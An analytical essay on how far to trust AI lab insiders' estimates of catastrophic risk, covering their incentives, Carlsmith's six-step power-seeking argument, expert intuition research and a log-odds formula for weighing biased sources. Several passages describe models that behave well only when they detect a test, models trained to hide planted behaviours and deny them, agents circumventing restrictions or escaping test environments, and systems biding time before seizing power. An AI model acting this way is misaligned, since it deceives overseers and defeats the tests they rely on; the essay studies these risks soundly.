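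Sacks proposed a test in September 2026. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. If they don't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But in the same post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said that slowing down would be good business, because the companies could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want predictable models. By his account, the labs would be serving their own interests whether they slowed down or not. A worried lab might also refuse to slow down alone because it expected a less careful rival to overtake it.

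Some critics avoid the question of motive. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and he includes the warning from Coxon, who had just resigned. Seymour says in *Jacobin* that he doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith. These critics may be right about the effect of the warnings, but a warning can help a company's sales and still be sincere and correct. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *If Anyone Builds It* that we can learn a little about how far to trust chief executives from whether talk of danger is profitable, but not whether the danger is real. But for an outsider who can't see the internal evidence, deciding how far to trust them is a large part of the problem.

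### Outsiders have interests too

Insiders can fairly reply that their critics aren't neutral either. An organisation that exists to warn about extinction would struggle to raise money if it announced that the risk was tiny. When critics objected to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists, Katja Grace told Scientific American that such criticism was "probably hard to head off", but added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction.

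Some of the outside money comes from people who also own part of a lab. According to a Townhall column, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and fund AI safety work. The column presents this as a sign that Anthropic's owners are paying for the campaign to regulate it. But a donor who was worried about AI from the start might support safety groups and invest in the lab he considered most careful.

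Reputation matters as well. Yudkowsky and Soares could hardly conclude that AI is fairly safe after publishing a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us*, and would find it awkward to say the companies were right about the power of their products. Politicians have interests too. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports Sacks's claim that they gain from amplifying fear of AI in an election season. Sacks also has a position to defend, since he advised a president who rejects stricter rules for AI.

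These interests are harder to measure than money. Oostrom concentrated on financial incentives because she could link them to a particular drug more directly than academic or government incentives. But that doesn't mean everyone is equally biased. A professor with a permanent post who has never written about extinction would lose little by changing her mind, while an Anthropic employee could lose a fortune if the public turned against the company. Researchers who ran independently funded drug trials also had careers and past opinions to protect, yet the drug companies' trials still produced results more favourable to their own products.

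## The case that builders are expert on only some parts of the question

Anyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe has to judge several things, including what AI systems will be able to do, whether engineers can control them, which companies will be careless and how governments will react. Both explanations so far have treated these as a single judgment that is either well informed or distorted, but a job at a frontier lab helps with some of them much more than with others.

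### A catastrophe estimate in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the question into six claims. He considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

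| Step | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some APS systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
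| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will destroy most of the potential value of humanity's future | 95% |

Each probability assumes that all the claims above it are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them to get about 5.1% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10% but didn't give new figures for the separate steps, so the examples below use the original ones.

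He asked readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What a lab employee could know about each step

On timelines, a lab employee knows how capable the unreleased models are, what they cost to train and whether larger training runs still bring the expected improvements. This knowledge would help a lot with a forecast about next year but less with one about 2070, because outsiders will probably see the same models decades before then.

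Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that businesses might manage with collections of specialised systems that don't plan or think strategically. A lab knows what its customers pay for, and its researchers may notice that models learn to plan even when nobody trains them to. Customers also know what they pay for, so the lab's advantage here is modest.

Access should help most in judging how difficult alignment is. Carlsmith put the probability that it would be difficult at only 40%, partly because developers might remove most power-seeking by training hard against any they could observe, and partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. Labs can try both the training and the testing on their own models. An employee may know that a model stopped misbehaving after this kind of training, or that it stopped only when it detected a test. She may also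 know about failed fixes that her company never wrote up.

For high-impact failures, an employee knows how her own company treats safety in practice, which outsiders find hard to learn. For example, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), published shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith said he didn't know the details of the company's policy advocacy. But an employee knows little about other organisations, and Carlsmith's main reason for expecting disasters was that many organisations will build these systems, and he thought the less responsible ones would take risks that put pressure on the others.

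Whether AI disempowers humanity depends on what people do after the first trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Governments could force companies to recall products, pass new laws or agree on a worldwide ban. Carlsmith mentions that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that humanity has so far avoided cloning people. Engineers have no special insight into whether governments would show the same restraint with AI.

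The last step, whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe, is largely a question of values. Someone who thinks AI systems would create a good future without humans will give catastrophe a low probability, and unpublished test results can't show whether she is right.

### How far one step can move the total

Suppose an employee sees test results that convince her to raise her figure for alignment difficulty from 40% to 60%. If she leaves the other figures alone, her total risk estimate rises by half, from about 5.1% to about 7.7%. That change is still smaller than the swings in Carlsmith's estimate from one mood to another.

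Even if she became certain that alignment was that difficult, the total would rise only to 12.8%. If she were also certain about timelines and incentives, it would reach 24.7%. So knowing more about the models is not enough to justify an estimate of 50%, which Geoffrey Irving gave when he compared extinction to a coin toss. Someone who puts the risk that high must either be more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the later steps or have other routes to catastrophe in mind.

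Good news can change the total more than bad news can, since a probability near zero at any step makes the whole product near zero. But the alignment difficulty step covers every APS system that anyone could build by 2070, so one lab's success with its current models can't justify a probability near zero for that step.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of steps in this way makes the risk look too small. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it could avoid catastrophe. Carlsmith himself warns that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of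 his claims are false.

The choice of framing also affects how much inside information matters. Suppose that safety requires alignment to work, rival companies to be careful and governments to respond well. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three go right is about 51%. A lab employee who becomes certain that alignment will work raises this only to 64%, because she has learned nothing about the rivals or the governments. If she becomes certain that alignment will fail, the chance drops to zero. In this framing, an insider's alarm changes the estimate more than her reassurance does, while the reverse is true in Carlsmith's chain.

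### Where people actually disagree

In 2023, superforecasters working for Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, estimated the probabilities of the same six steps in a project funded by Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that they were more pessimistic than he was about the steps that insiders know most about. They gave 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. Multiplied together, these come to 42%, twice his figure of 21%.

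The forecasters were much more optimistic about the other three steps, giving 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Those three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith. Multiplying all six of the forecasters' estimates gives about 0.2%, although their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the gap between them and Carlsmith comes from the last step, which he considers more a matter of ethics than forecasting. Even without it, his figures for high-impact failures and disempowerment multiply to about 20 times theirs.

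Suppose Anthropic had shown all its files to these forecasters, and they had become certain that APS systems were coming, that companies would want them and that alignment was very difficult. If they had kept their other estimates the same, the product of all their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of their disagreement with Carlsmith was about how well the world would cope, and an AI lab's files contain little about that.

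The superforecasters may still have been wrong. Carlsmith read their arguments and mostly wasn't persuaded, and he pointed out that their record is less proven on long-term questions.

A project by the Forecasting Research Institute also supports this view. It brought together people worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe were roughly 20 percentage points apart. The institute expected one of the best short-term questions to close that gap by about 1 point. This is an average over the possible answers, and a surprising one could matter much more. Still, a lab employee who learned the answer early would usually settle only a small part of the disagreement.

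### Sorting the parts of the question

The same sorting works for any estimate of catastrophic risk, whether or not the person who made it used Carlsmith's six steps:

| Part of the question | How much access to a lab helps | Who else might know |
|---|---|---|
| What the next models can do | A lot | Everyone, after release |
| How the lab trains its models | A lot | Former employees, for a while |
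| How its models have misbehaved | A lot | Outside testers, in part |
| How the company treats safety | A lot | Very few people |
| How rival companies behave | A little, through contacts | Staff at those companies |
| How governments would respond | Very little for most staff | Officials and political scientists |
| How well society would withstand an attack or accident | Very little | People who run hospitals, banks and power grids |
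| How systems that don't exist yet will behave | A little, from earlier models | Nobody |

Psychologists call it fractionated expertise when people in a profession have real skill at some of its tasks and none at others. AI researchers may not see their field this way. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms, universities and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. That view is reasonable for the first three rows of the table, but an official who has managed a national emergency probably knows more than a computer scientist about how governments would respond.

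Carlsmith has since become an insider, so he may eventually provide a small test of the knowledge explanation. He now works at Anthropic on the document that describes how its model Claude should behave, according to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*. Before he started, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, so the increase from his 5% estimate didn't come from working at a lab. He expected to learn a great deal there, but acknowledged that the company might be an echo chamber and that owning its shares could distort his views.

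If he published new figures for the six steps, readers could see which had changed. A large change in his estimate of alignment difficulty would fit the knowledge explanation, but a large change in how he expects governments to respond would be harder to explain by what he had seen inside, and might have more to do with his new colleagues.

### Do the later steps depend on alignment?

This test works only if insiders' extra knowledge is limited to alignment, and it may not be. The employee in the earlier example changed only her estimate of how difficult alignment is. In practice she would probably change other estimates too, because how well the world copes depends partly on how well alignment goes.

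Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect this. If a safe system costs much more to build than a risky one, careful companies will fall behind and governments will find it harder to make everyone follow their example. He calls this extra cost an alignment tax. A system with bad objectives may also behave well for a long time after release, until seeking power becomes worth the risk, so it matters a lot whether anyone can detect the problem before then. And if AI systems take over much of the work of developing AI, capabilities could rise so quickly that nobody has time to respond. Lab employees know more than outsiders about what today's safety methods cost, how much their monitoring misses and how much of their own work AI already does.

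If the employee's test results also lead her to raise her estimates for high-impact failures from 65% to 75% and for disempowerment from 40% to 50%, the total rises to 11.1%, more than double the original. Changing alignment difficulty alone raised it to 7.7%.

However, Carlsmith's figures already include part of this dependence. His 40% for disempowerment assumes that alignment has turned out to be difficult and that AI has already done more than $1 trillion of damage. If the employee has learned only that alignment is difficult, she has no reason to raise the 40%. She would need to know something more specific, such as that the safe method doubles the cost of a model or that monitoring misses most misbehaviour. She might also find it easier than an outsider to imagine a world with badly aligned systems. Carlsmith warns that people often fail to imagine this properly, and so treat the steps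 as more independent than they are.

The objection is therefore partly right, because what insiders know about disempowerment that others don't concerns the technology, not the politics. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made this distinction in an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post about joining the company. Karnofsky imagined running a lab whose AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, though nobody was sure. Whether he would pause depended mainly on what a pause could achieve, which he called "an inherently difficult political judgement". It might lead to serious regulation, or other companies might laugh and carry on. He said he would ask his policy team and people with contacts at other companies, so he would have needed help with the decision even with all the lab's evidence about the model.

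### The certainty trough

Even on alignment, people who know more may be less sure of themselves. MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied weapons designers, drew on his research into missile guidance to describe a pattern called the certainty trough, in which uncertainty dips at a middle distance from the making of a technology. The makers are fairly uncertain, because they know how they got their results. Committed users, who rely on the technology but didn't produce the evidence for it, are the least uncertain. People who distrust the whole enterprise or prefer a rival technology are the most uncertain.

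For example, an engineer who works on a missile's guidance system knows which assumptions went into its official accuracy figure. An officer who plans around the missile may simply use the figure, while someone who wants the money spent on bombers instead has a motive to question it.

At an AI lab, the makers are the researchers who train and test the models. The committed users might include a start-up that builds its product on one of those models, or a company that supplies the chips. Suppose a model passes a safety test. The researcher who ran the test knows that the model may have recognised it as a test, but the start-up only sees the pass. If the start-up's founder thinks there is almost no chance of disaster, the researcher's doubts about the test will make her estimate higher than his. She could therefore sound alarmed because she knows the reassuring evidence is weak, even if she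 has seen no sign of danger. Knowing how weak the evidence is should also make her doubt anyone who is certain of doom.

Some of the people already quoted fit this pattern. Jensen Huang, who supplies the chips, was sure there was nothing to worry about. Greg Brockman, who co-founded a lab, said no one knew how hard alignment would be. But Yann LeCun put the risk below 1% while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and the pattern would predict more doubt from him.

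Systematic evidence is scarce. Bennett (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, interviewed 23 people who develop or apply AI and observed one at work in an industry lab. The interviewees said they relied on intuition and rules of thumb to cope with uncertainty they couldn't remove. MacKenzie would expect this of makers, but Bennett had no group of committed users to compare them with, and being unsure how to build a model doesn't necessarily mean being unsure about the risk of extinction.

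O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey supports a related idea, that "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. But they mainly found that researchers had a wide range of worries, and people can disagree while each of them is quite certain. People further away were also less enchanted. In the survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, against 57% of the British public in a separate survey. Sceptical outsiders do fit the far side of MacKenzie's graph, but the survey can't confirm the dip in the middle, because it didn't separate out committed users and most of the researchers it reached worked at universities.

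Myanna Lahsen's study of climate modelling suggests that the graph may be too simple for AI labs. She interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. She found it difficult to separate makers from users, partly because people in many places contribute to the models. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting flaws in their own models.

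Both complications probably apply to frontier labs. A researcher who trains a model may rely on a colleague's safety tests without knowing how the colleague ran them. She is then only a committed user of the safety evidence, even though she helped make the model. An outsider who spends weeks trying to make the model misbehave may find faults she missed.

A survey could check whether labs fit the pattern by asking for ranges instead of single numbers. Lab researchers and the companies that build products on their models could each estimate, for instance, how often the next model will break its safety rules in a standard test. If labs fit the pattern, their researchers should give wider ranges than the companies do.

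## When an engineer's intuition about danger can be trusted

Some insiders have a sense of danger, or of safety, that they can't fully explain. Skilled people in other professions have similar intuitions, some of them remarkably accurate. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, spent several years working out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they had expected to disagree on many points but ended up agreeing on most of them.

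### Two traditions and two conditions

Klein's tradition, called naturalistic decision making, studies experts at work and tends to admire them. It grew out of research on chess masters, who recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and can find a good move without calculating every possibility. Klein found something similar in fire commanders. They usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. He had guessed that they compared two options.

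Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but interviews about particular cases revealed a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

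Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, called heuristics and biases, look for errors in judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only some of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman recognised the problem from the Israeli army, where he had assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well he would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but Kahneman continued to feel certain about them.

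Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition is a form of recognition. A situation provides a cue, the cue brings back something from memory, and the memory supplies the answer. The nurse recognises a sick baby in much the same way as anyone recognises that a friend looks tired. Two conditions follow from this:

- The environment must have high validity, which means that there are stable links between cues that someone could identify and what happens next.
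- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those links, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

High validity doesn't require certainty. A good poker player loses many hands that she played well, but her skill still pays off over time.

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions, but people who make long-term political forecasts do not. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, interpret the same research as putting the experts marginally ahead. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts. They suggest that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can know how.

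### Why confidence and experience can mislead

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets these conditions, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so weak evidence can produce strong conviction if it is repeated. Ten colleagues at a lab who have all read the same internal memo may feel they have ten separate reasons for worry or reassurance. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception, and in one study it rained 90% of the time when they gave a 90% chance of rain. Forecasters make predictions every day and learn within a day whether they were right.

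Experience can even make judgment worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, so more practice would only have made him more confident.

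Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where someone learns with the setting where she applies what she learned. They call the environment kind if the two match, and wicked if important cases are missing from her experience, if the cases have changed since she learned, or if her own actions affected the results, as the physician's did.

Kahneman and Klein think that fractionated expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, is the norm. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Klein noticed that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman was more concerned about people such as intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and carry the resulting confidence over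 to long-term ones. Professions that recognize their limits have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. An AI engineer has these for only some of her judgments, so she could resemble either group.

### Four judgments an AI engineer makes

The entries below are rough estimates of whether the two conditions hold for four things an engineer at a frontier lab might judge.

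| Judgment | Cues | Feedback | Past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this training run going wrong? | The curve of prediction errors, hardware faults | Hours to weeks | Many small runs, few of the largest |
| What will the next model score on a benchmark? | Scores of smaller models, computing power, training data | Weeks to months | Dozens of models |
| Is this model misaligned? | Its answers, its behaviour in tests, its internal activity | Slow, and sometimes none | Few with a known answer |
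| Will a future system cause a catastrophe? | Nobody knows which cues matter | None in time to be useful | None |

Debugging a training run is the closest of these to fighting a fire. *Kind and Wicked* (Walton, 2024) makes a similar point about ordinary programming. A unit test, which checks one small piece of code, gives fast and accurate feedback, while designing a large system is often wicked because its goals are unclear. A training run probably falls in between.

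An engineer who restarts a training run whenever the curve looks bad never learns which runs would have recovered. Larrick and Feiler describe the same problem in hiring, where managers don't find out how the candidates they rejected would have performed. A lab could partly solve this problem by letting some small runs continue after an engineer predicts they will fail.

Benchmark scores also give clear feedback, since the model eventually takes the test. But researchers can be surprisingly bad at predicting which of two research ideas will score higher. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 language processing researchers pairs of ideas, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people judged each pair, and their majority vote was right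 for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about the same as guessing. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers using the same 45 pairs.

The researchers didn't share much of an intuition either. Each one agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, only somewhat more often than if five people had flipped coins, in which case each would match the majority about 69% of the time.

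Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, which suggests that useful cues exist and that the researchers hadn't learned them. Kahneman and Klein would expect this, because formulas outperform people where cues are weak, partly by applying the cues more consistently. But 45 pairs is a small sample, and a group whose true accuracy was 60% would do as badly as these researchers a little less than one time in ten.

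*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a more favorable view of researchers, saying that they routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work even though results are very hard to predict. Comparing two new ideas is also harder than predicting the score of a larger version of an existing model, because an engineer can predict that score by extending a trend. Labs do make such forecasts, and their past accuracy is a better guide to their reliability than how confident anyone feels.

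Learning to judge whether a model is misaligned is much harder, because an engineer rarely finds out for certain whether she was right. If she suspects that a model is hiding something and finds nothing, she may have been wrong or she may not have looked hard enough. To practise, she needs models whose faults someone else already knows. Earlier work had provided only a handful of these. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country.

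An AI investigator then examined the models and could make ten guesses about each hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools. These figures don't measure how well a person would do, but engineers could train on such models much as pilots train on simulators. As with the nurses, a lab could also ask a researcher exactly what made her suspicious of a model, then check whether the same cue appears in models with known faults.

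Practice of this kind might not carry over to real cases, because a behaviour that someone planted may look quite different from one that arises by accident. Even with planted behaviours, success depended heavily on how the models had learned them. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped little with models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

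Nobody can practise judging whether a future system will cause a catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein describe firefighters who have seen many fires, but never one in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. An engineer who imagines an AI system far more capable than any she has worked with is in a worse position, because she doesn't know whether it will resemble those systems.

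People can sometimes learn from other people's experience. Larrick and Feiler point out that societies learned which mushrooms are poisonous because onlookers noticed who died. People couldn't learn about human extinction this way, because nobody would be left to observe it.

None of this counts against an explicit argument. Anyone can check the steps in Carlsmith's estimate, and an engineer who supplies a measurement for one of them isn't asking people to trust her instincts. It also doesn't count against predictions of disaster that can soon be checked. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, many industry insiders expect a major AI event within six to 12 months. Executives think it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. By October 2027 people will know whether this happened,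 provided they can agree on what counts as major. If the insiders are right, they will have shown skill at predicting cyberattacks, but they could still be wrong about extinction.

### Can small failures teach people about a large one?

Firefighters can learn the warning signs of a deadly building collapse from partial collapses and narrow escapes. AI engineers might learn about catastrophe in the same way. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models behaved unexpectedly. Outsiders have read about only a few of these, so if people can learn about large failures from small ones, insiders have a considerable advantage.

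OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work for long periods failed in new ways while a limited number of staff were using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before letting staff use it again. An engineer who went through this probably has a better sense of what such a model might do next.

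Engineers can best predict a large failure from small ones when both have the same cause and the same early signs. Suppose agents sometimes get around a restriction because it stops them finishing a task. If a more capable agent gets around a more important restriction for the same reason, engineers who studied the earlier cases should be able to anticipate it. To make such predictions, engineers also need to notice the small failures and interpret them correctly.

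People often misinterpret near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. They studied responses to near misses in several settings, including a house in the path of a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations tend to count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, as NASA did when space shuttles with damaged seals landed safely in the years before the Challenger disaster.

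An AI lab could easily mistake good luck for working safeguards. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment and does no harm. The safeguards worked if a monitor caught it, but the lab was lucky if the agent just happened to reach a computer with nothing important on it. Two engineers who read the same logs could disagree about which happened, leaving one reassured and the other alarmed.

Even careful engineers can draw the wrong lesson if a more capable system behaves differently, unless the change follows a known rule. For example, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may change. A model that recognises tests could behave well only while someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest, and found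 that this ability grows predictably with size. If so, engineers could measure it in small models and roughly estimate it in a large one.

But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for the same curve in 11 models and didn't find it. In two of the three model families, the signal didn't rise steadily with size, and it moved to a different part of the network in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models recognise a test by the prompt's format, while larger ones often work it out by reasoning. An engineer who had learned on small models to disguise a test by changing its format could be fooled by a larger one. All these models are far smaller than the ones frontier labs now train, so what happens at the frontier is uncertain.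 OpenAI's experience gives some reason for concern. Its existing tests had missed the new failures, and it warns that tests meant for models that work for shorter periods may miss what longer-running ones do.

Training can also hide the warning signs. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to hidden behaviours, the models confessed far less often but still had the behaviours. An engineer who counted only confessions would have thought the problem was nearly solved. She would be a little like the typhoid physician, because her own intervention produced the evidence that seems to prove her right. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to check the result.

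Finally, some large failures may have no small version. Carlsmith raises the possibility of a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take power. Such a system would give engineers no near misses of that kind to study. Tens of thousands of small failures can show how often small failures occur, but not how often one grows into a catastrophe, because none of them has. People who find this record reassuring and people who expect one of these failures eventually to end in disaster are both guessing at that rate.

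### Outsiders have no better training

Outsiders can't meet the two conditions for judging catastrophe either. A computer science professor has seen no more AI catastrophes than an engineer at Anthropic. Superforecasters get clear feedback on many questions about world events, so they can probably predict how governments will behave next year better than most engineers can. But they have had no feedback on extinction, and Carlsmith's doubt about their long-term record applies too.

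Suppose an engineer instinctively puts the risk at 30% and a professor puts it at 3%. If we discount the engineer's number because she has never had feedback on such judgments, we have to discount the professor's for the same reason. The weakness of her intuition isn't evidence that the risk is low, nor does it support an insider whose instinct is that everything will be fine.

The engineer may still have seen a safety method fail in a way the professor hasn't heard about. That would be a good reason for him to change his estimate, but she would have to tell him what she saw, because her alarm alone is weak evidence.

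## How to weigh an informed but interested source

An engineer at a frontier lab often can't tell a professor what she saw because her employer keeps the results confidential. He hears only her estimate of the risk and has to decide how far to change his own. He may throw away the best evidence he could get if he ignores her, but if he adopts her figure, he also adopts any error that her interests have added. Simple arithmetic can help him find a sensible position in between.

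### Log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the event happens. They are −2.94 for a risk of 5%, −4.60 for 1% and 0 for 50%.

Log-odds are a more sensible way to compare small probabilities than percentage points. Moving from 5% to 1% is a change of 4 percentage points, and moving from 5% to 21.5% is a change of 16.5. Both are a change of 1.65 in log-odds, because the first divides the odds by about five and the second multiplies them by about five.

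### A weighting formula

Suppose that an insider's report, in log-odds, has three parts:

report = best-informed estimate + bias + noise

The best-informed estimate is what someone with no stake in the answer would conclude from everything the lab knows. Bias is the shift away from that estimate caused by an insider's interests and loyalties, and colleagues may share it. Noise is variation from person to person or day to day, such as the changes in Carlsmith's estimate caused by mood.

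The professor doesn't know the size of any of these parts. He can describe his uncertainty about each one by its variance, which is the average squared distance from the value he expects. The estimate he held before hearing the report, his prior, has a variance too. It is large if he thinks the lab's evidence could change a reasonable person's mind a lot. Once he has heard the report, he should move part of the way towards it:

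new estimate = prior + w × (report − expected bias − prior)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + bias variance + noise variance / number of insiders)

If he hears from several insiders, "report" means the average of their estimates. Giving more weight to the more precise of two uncertain estimates is the standard way to combine them. It is exact if the uncertainties are independent and follow a bell curve.

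The knowledge explanation means that the prior variance is large, because insiders have seen things that would change an outsider's mind. The bias explanation could mean that the expected bias is large, that the bias is hard to predict, or both. The professor can subtract a bias of known size, so only his uncertainty about its size lowers the weight he gives insiders' judgment.

### A worked example

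Suppose the professor's prior is 5% and an insider tells him the risk is 1%. He expects her bias to lower her estimate by 0.5 in log-odds, and every variance is 1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Her report is −4.60 in log-odds. Taking out the expected bias raises it to −4.10, or about 1.6%. That is 1.15 below his prior of −2.94. He gives the corrected report a weight of 1 / (1 + 1 + 1), or one third, so he lowers his estimate by 0.38 to −3.33, or about 3.5%.

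If more insiders tell him the same thing, their individual errors tend to cancel out, but a bias they share doesn't:

| Who says the risk is 1% | Weight | Professor's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | 0.33 | 3.5% |
| Ten insiders with the same bias | 0.48 | 3.0% |
| Very many insiders with the same bias | 0.50 | 2.9% |
| Very many insiders at each of two labs with unrelated biases | 0.67 | 2.4% |
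| Very many insiders whose bias he knows to be exactly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.6% |

After the first ten insiders at a lab, asking more of their colleagues adds almost no information. Asking people at another lab whose interests are different would add more, as would anything that helped measure the insiders' shared bias.

The same formula applies to insiders who overstate the risk. If the professor expects an insider to exaggerate by 0.5, and that insider says 20%, he should raise his own estimate from 5% to about 7%.

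If he doesn't know which way an insider leans, he could set the expected bias to zero and raise its variance to, say, 4. One insider who said 1% would then lower his estimate only to 3.8%, and it would fall no further than 3.6% however many of her colleagues said the same.

An insider's opinion should also get less weight on parts of the question where access to a lab helps little, such as how governments would respond. If his prior variance on that part is 0.25 and the other variances are still 1, the weight on one insider's opinion falls from one third to one ninth.

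He would move his estimate too far if he treated an error colleagues share, because they all rely on the same misleading memo, as noise rather than bias. He would also move it too far if his 5% already reflects what insiders have said in public, because he would be counting their opinion twice.

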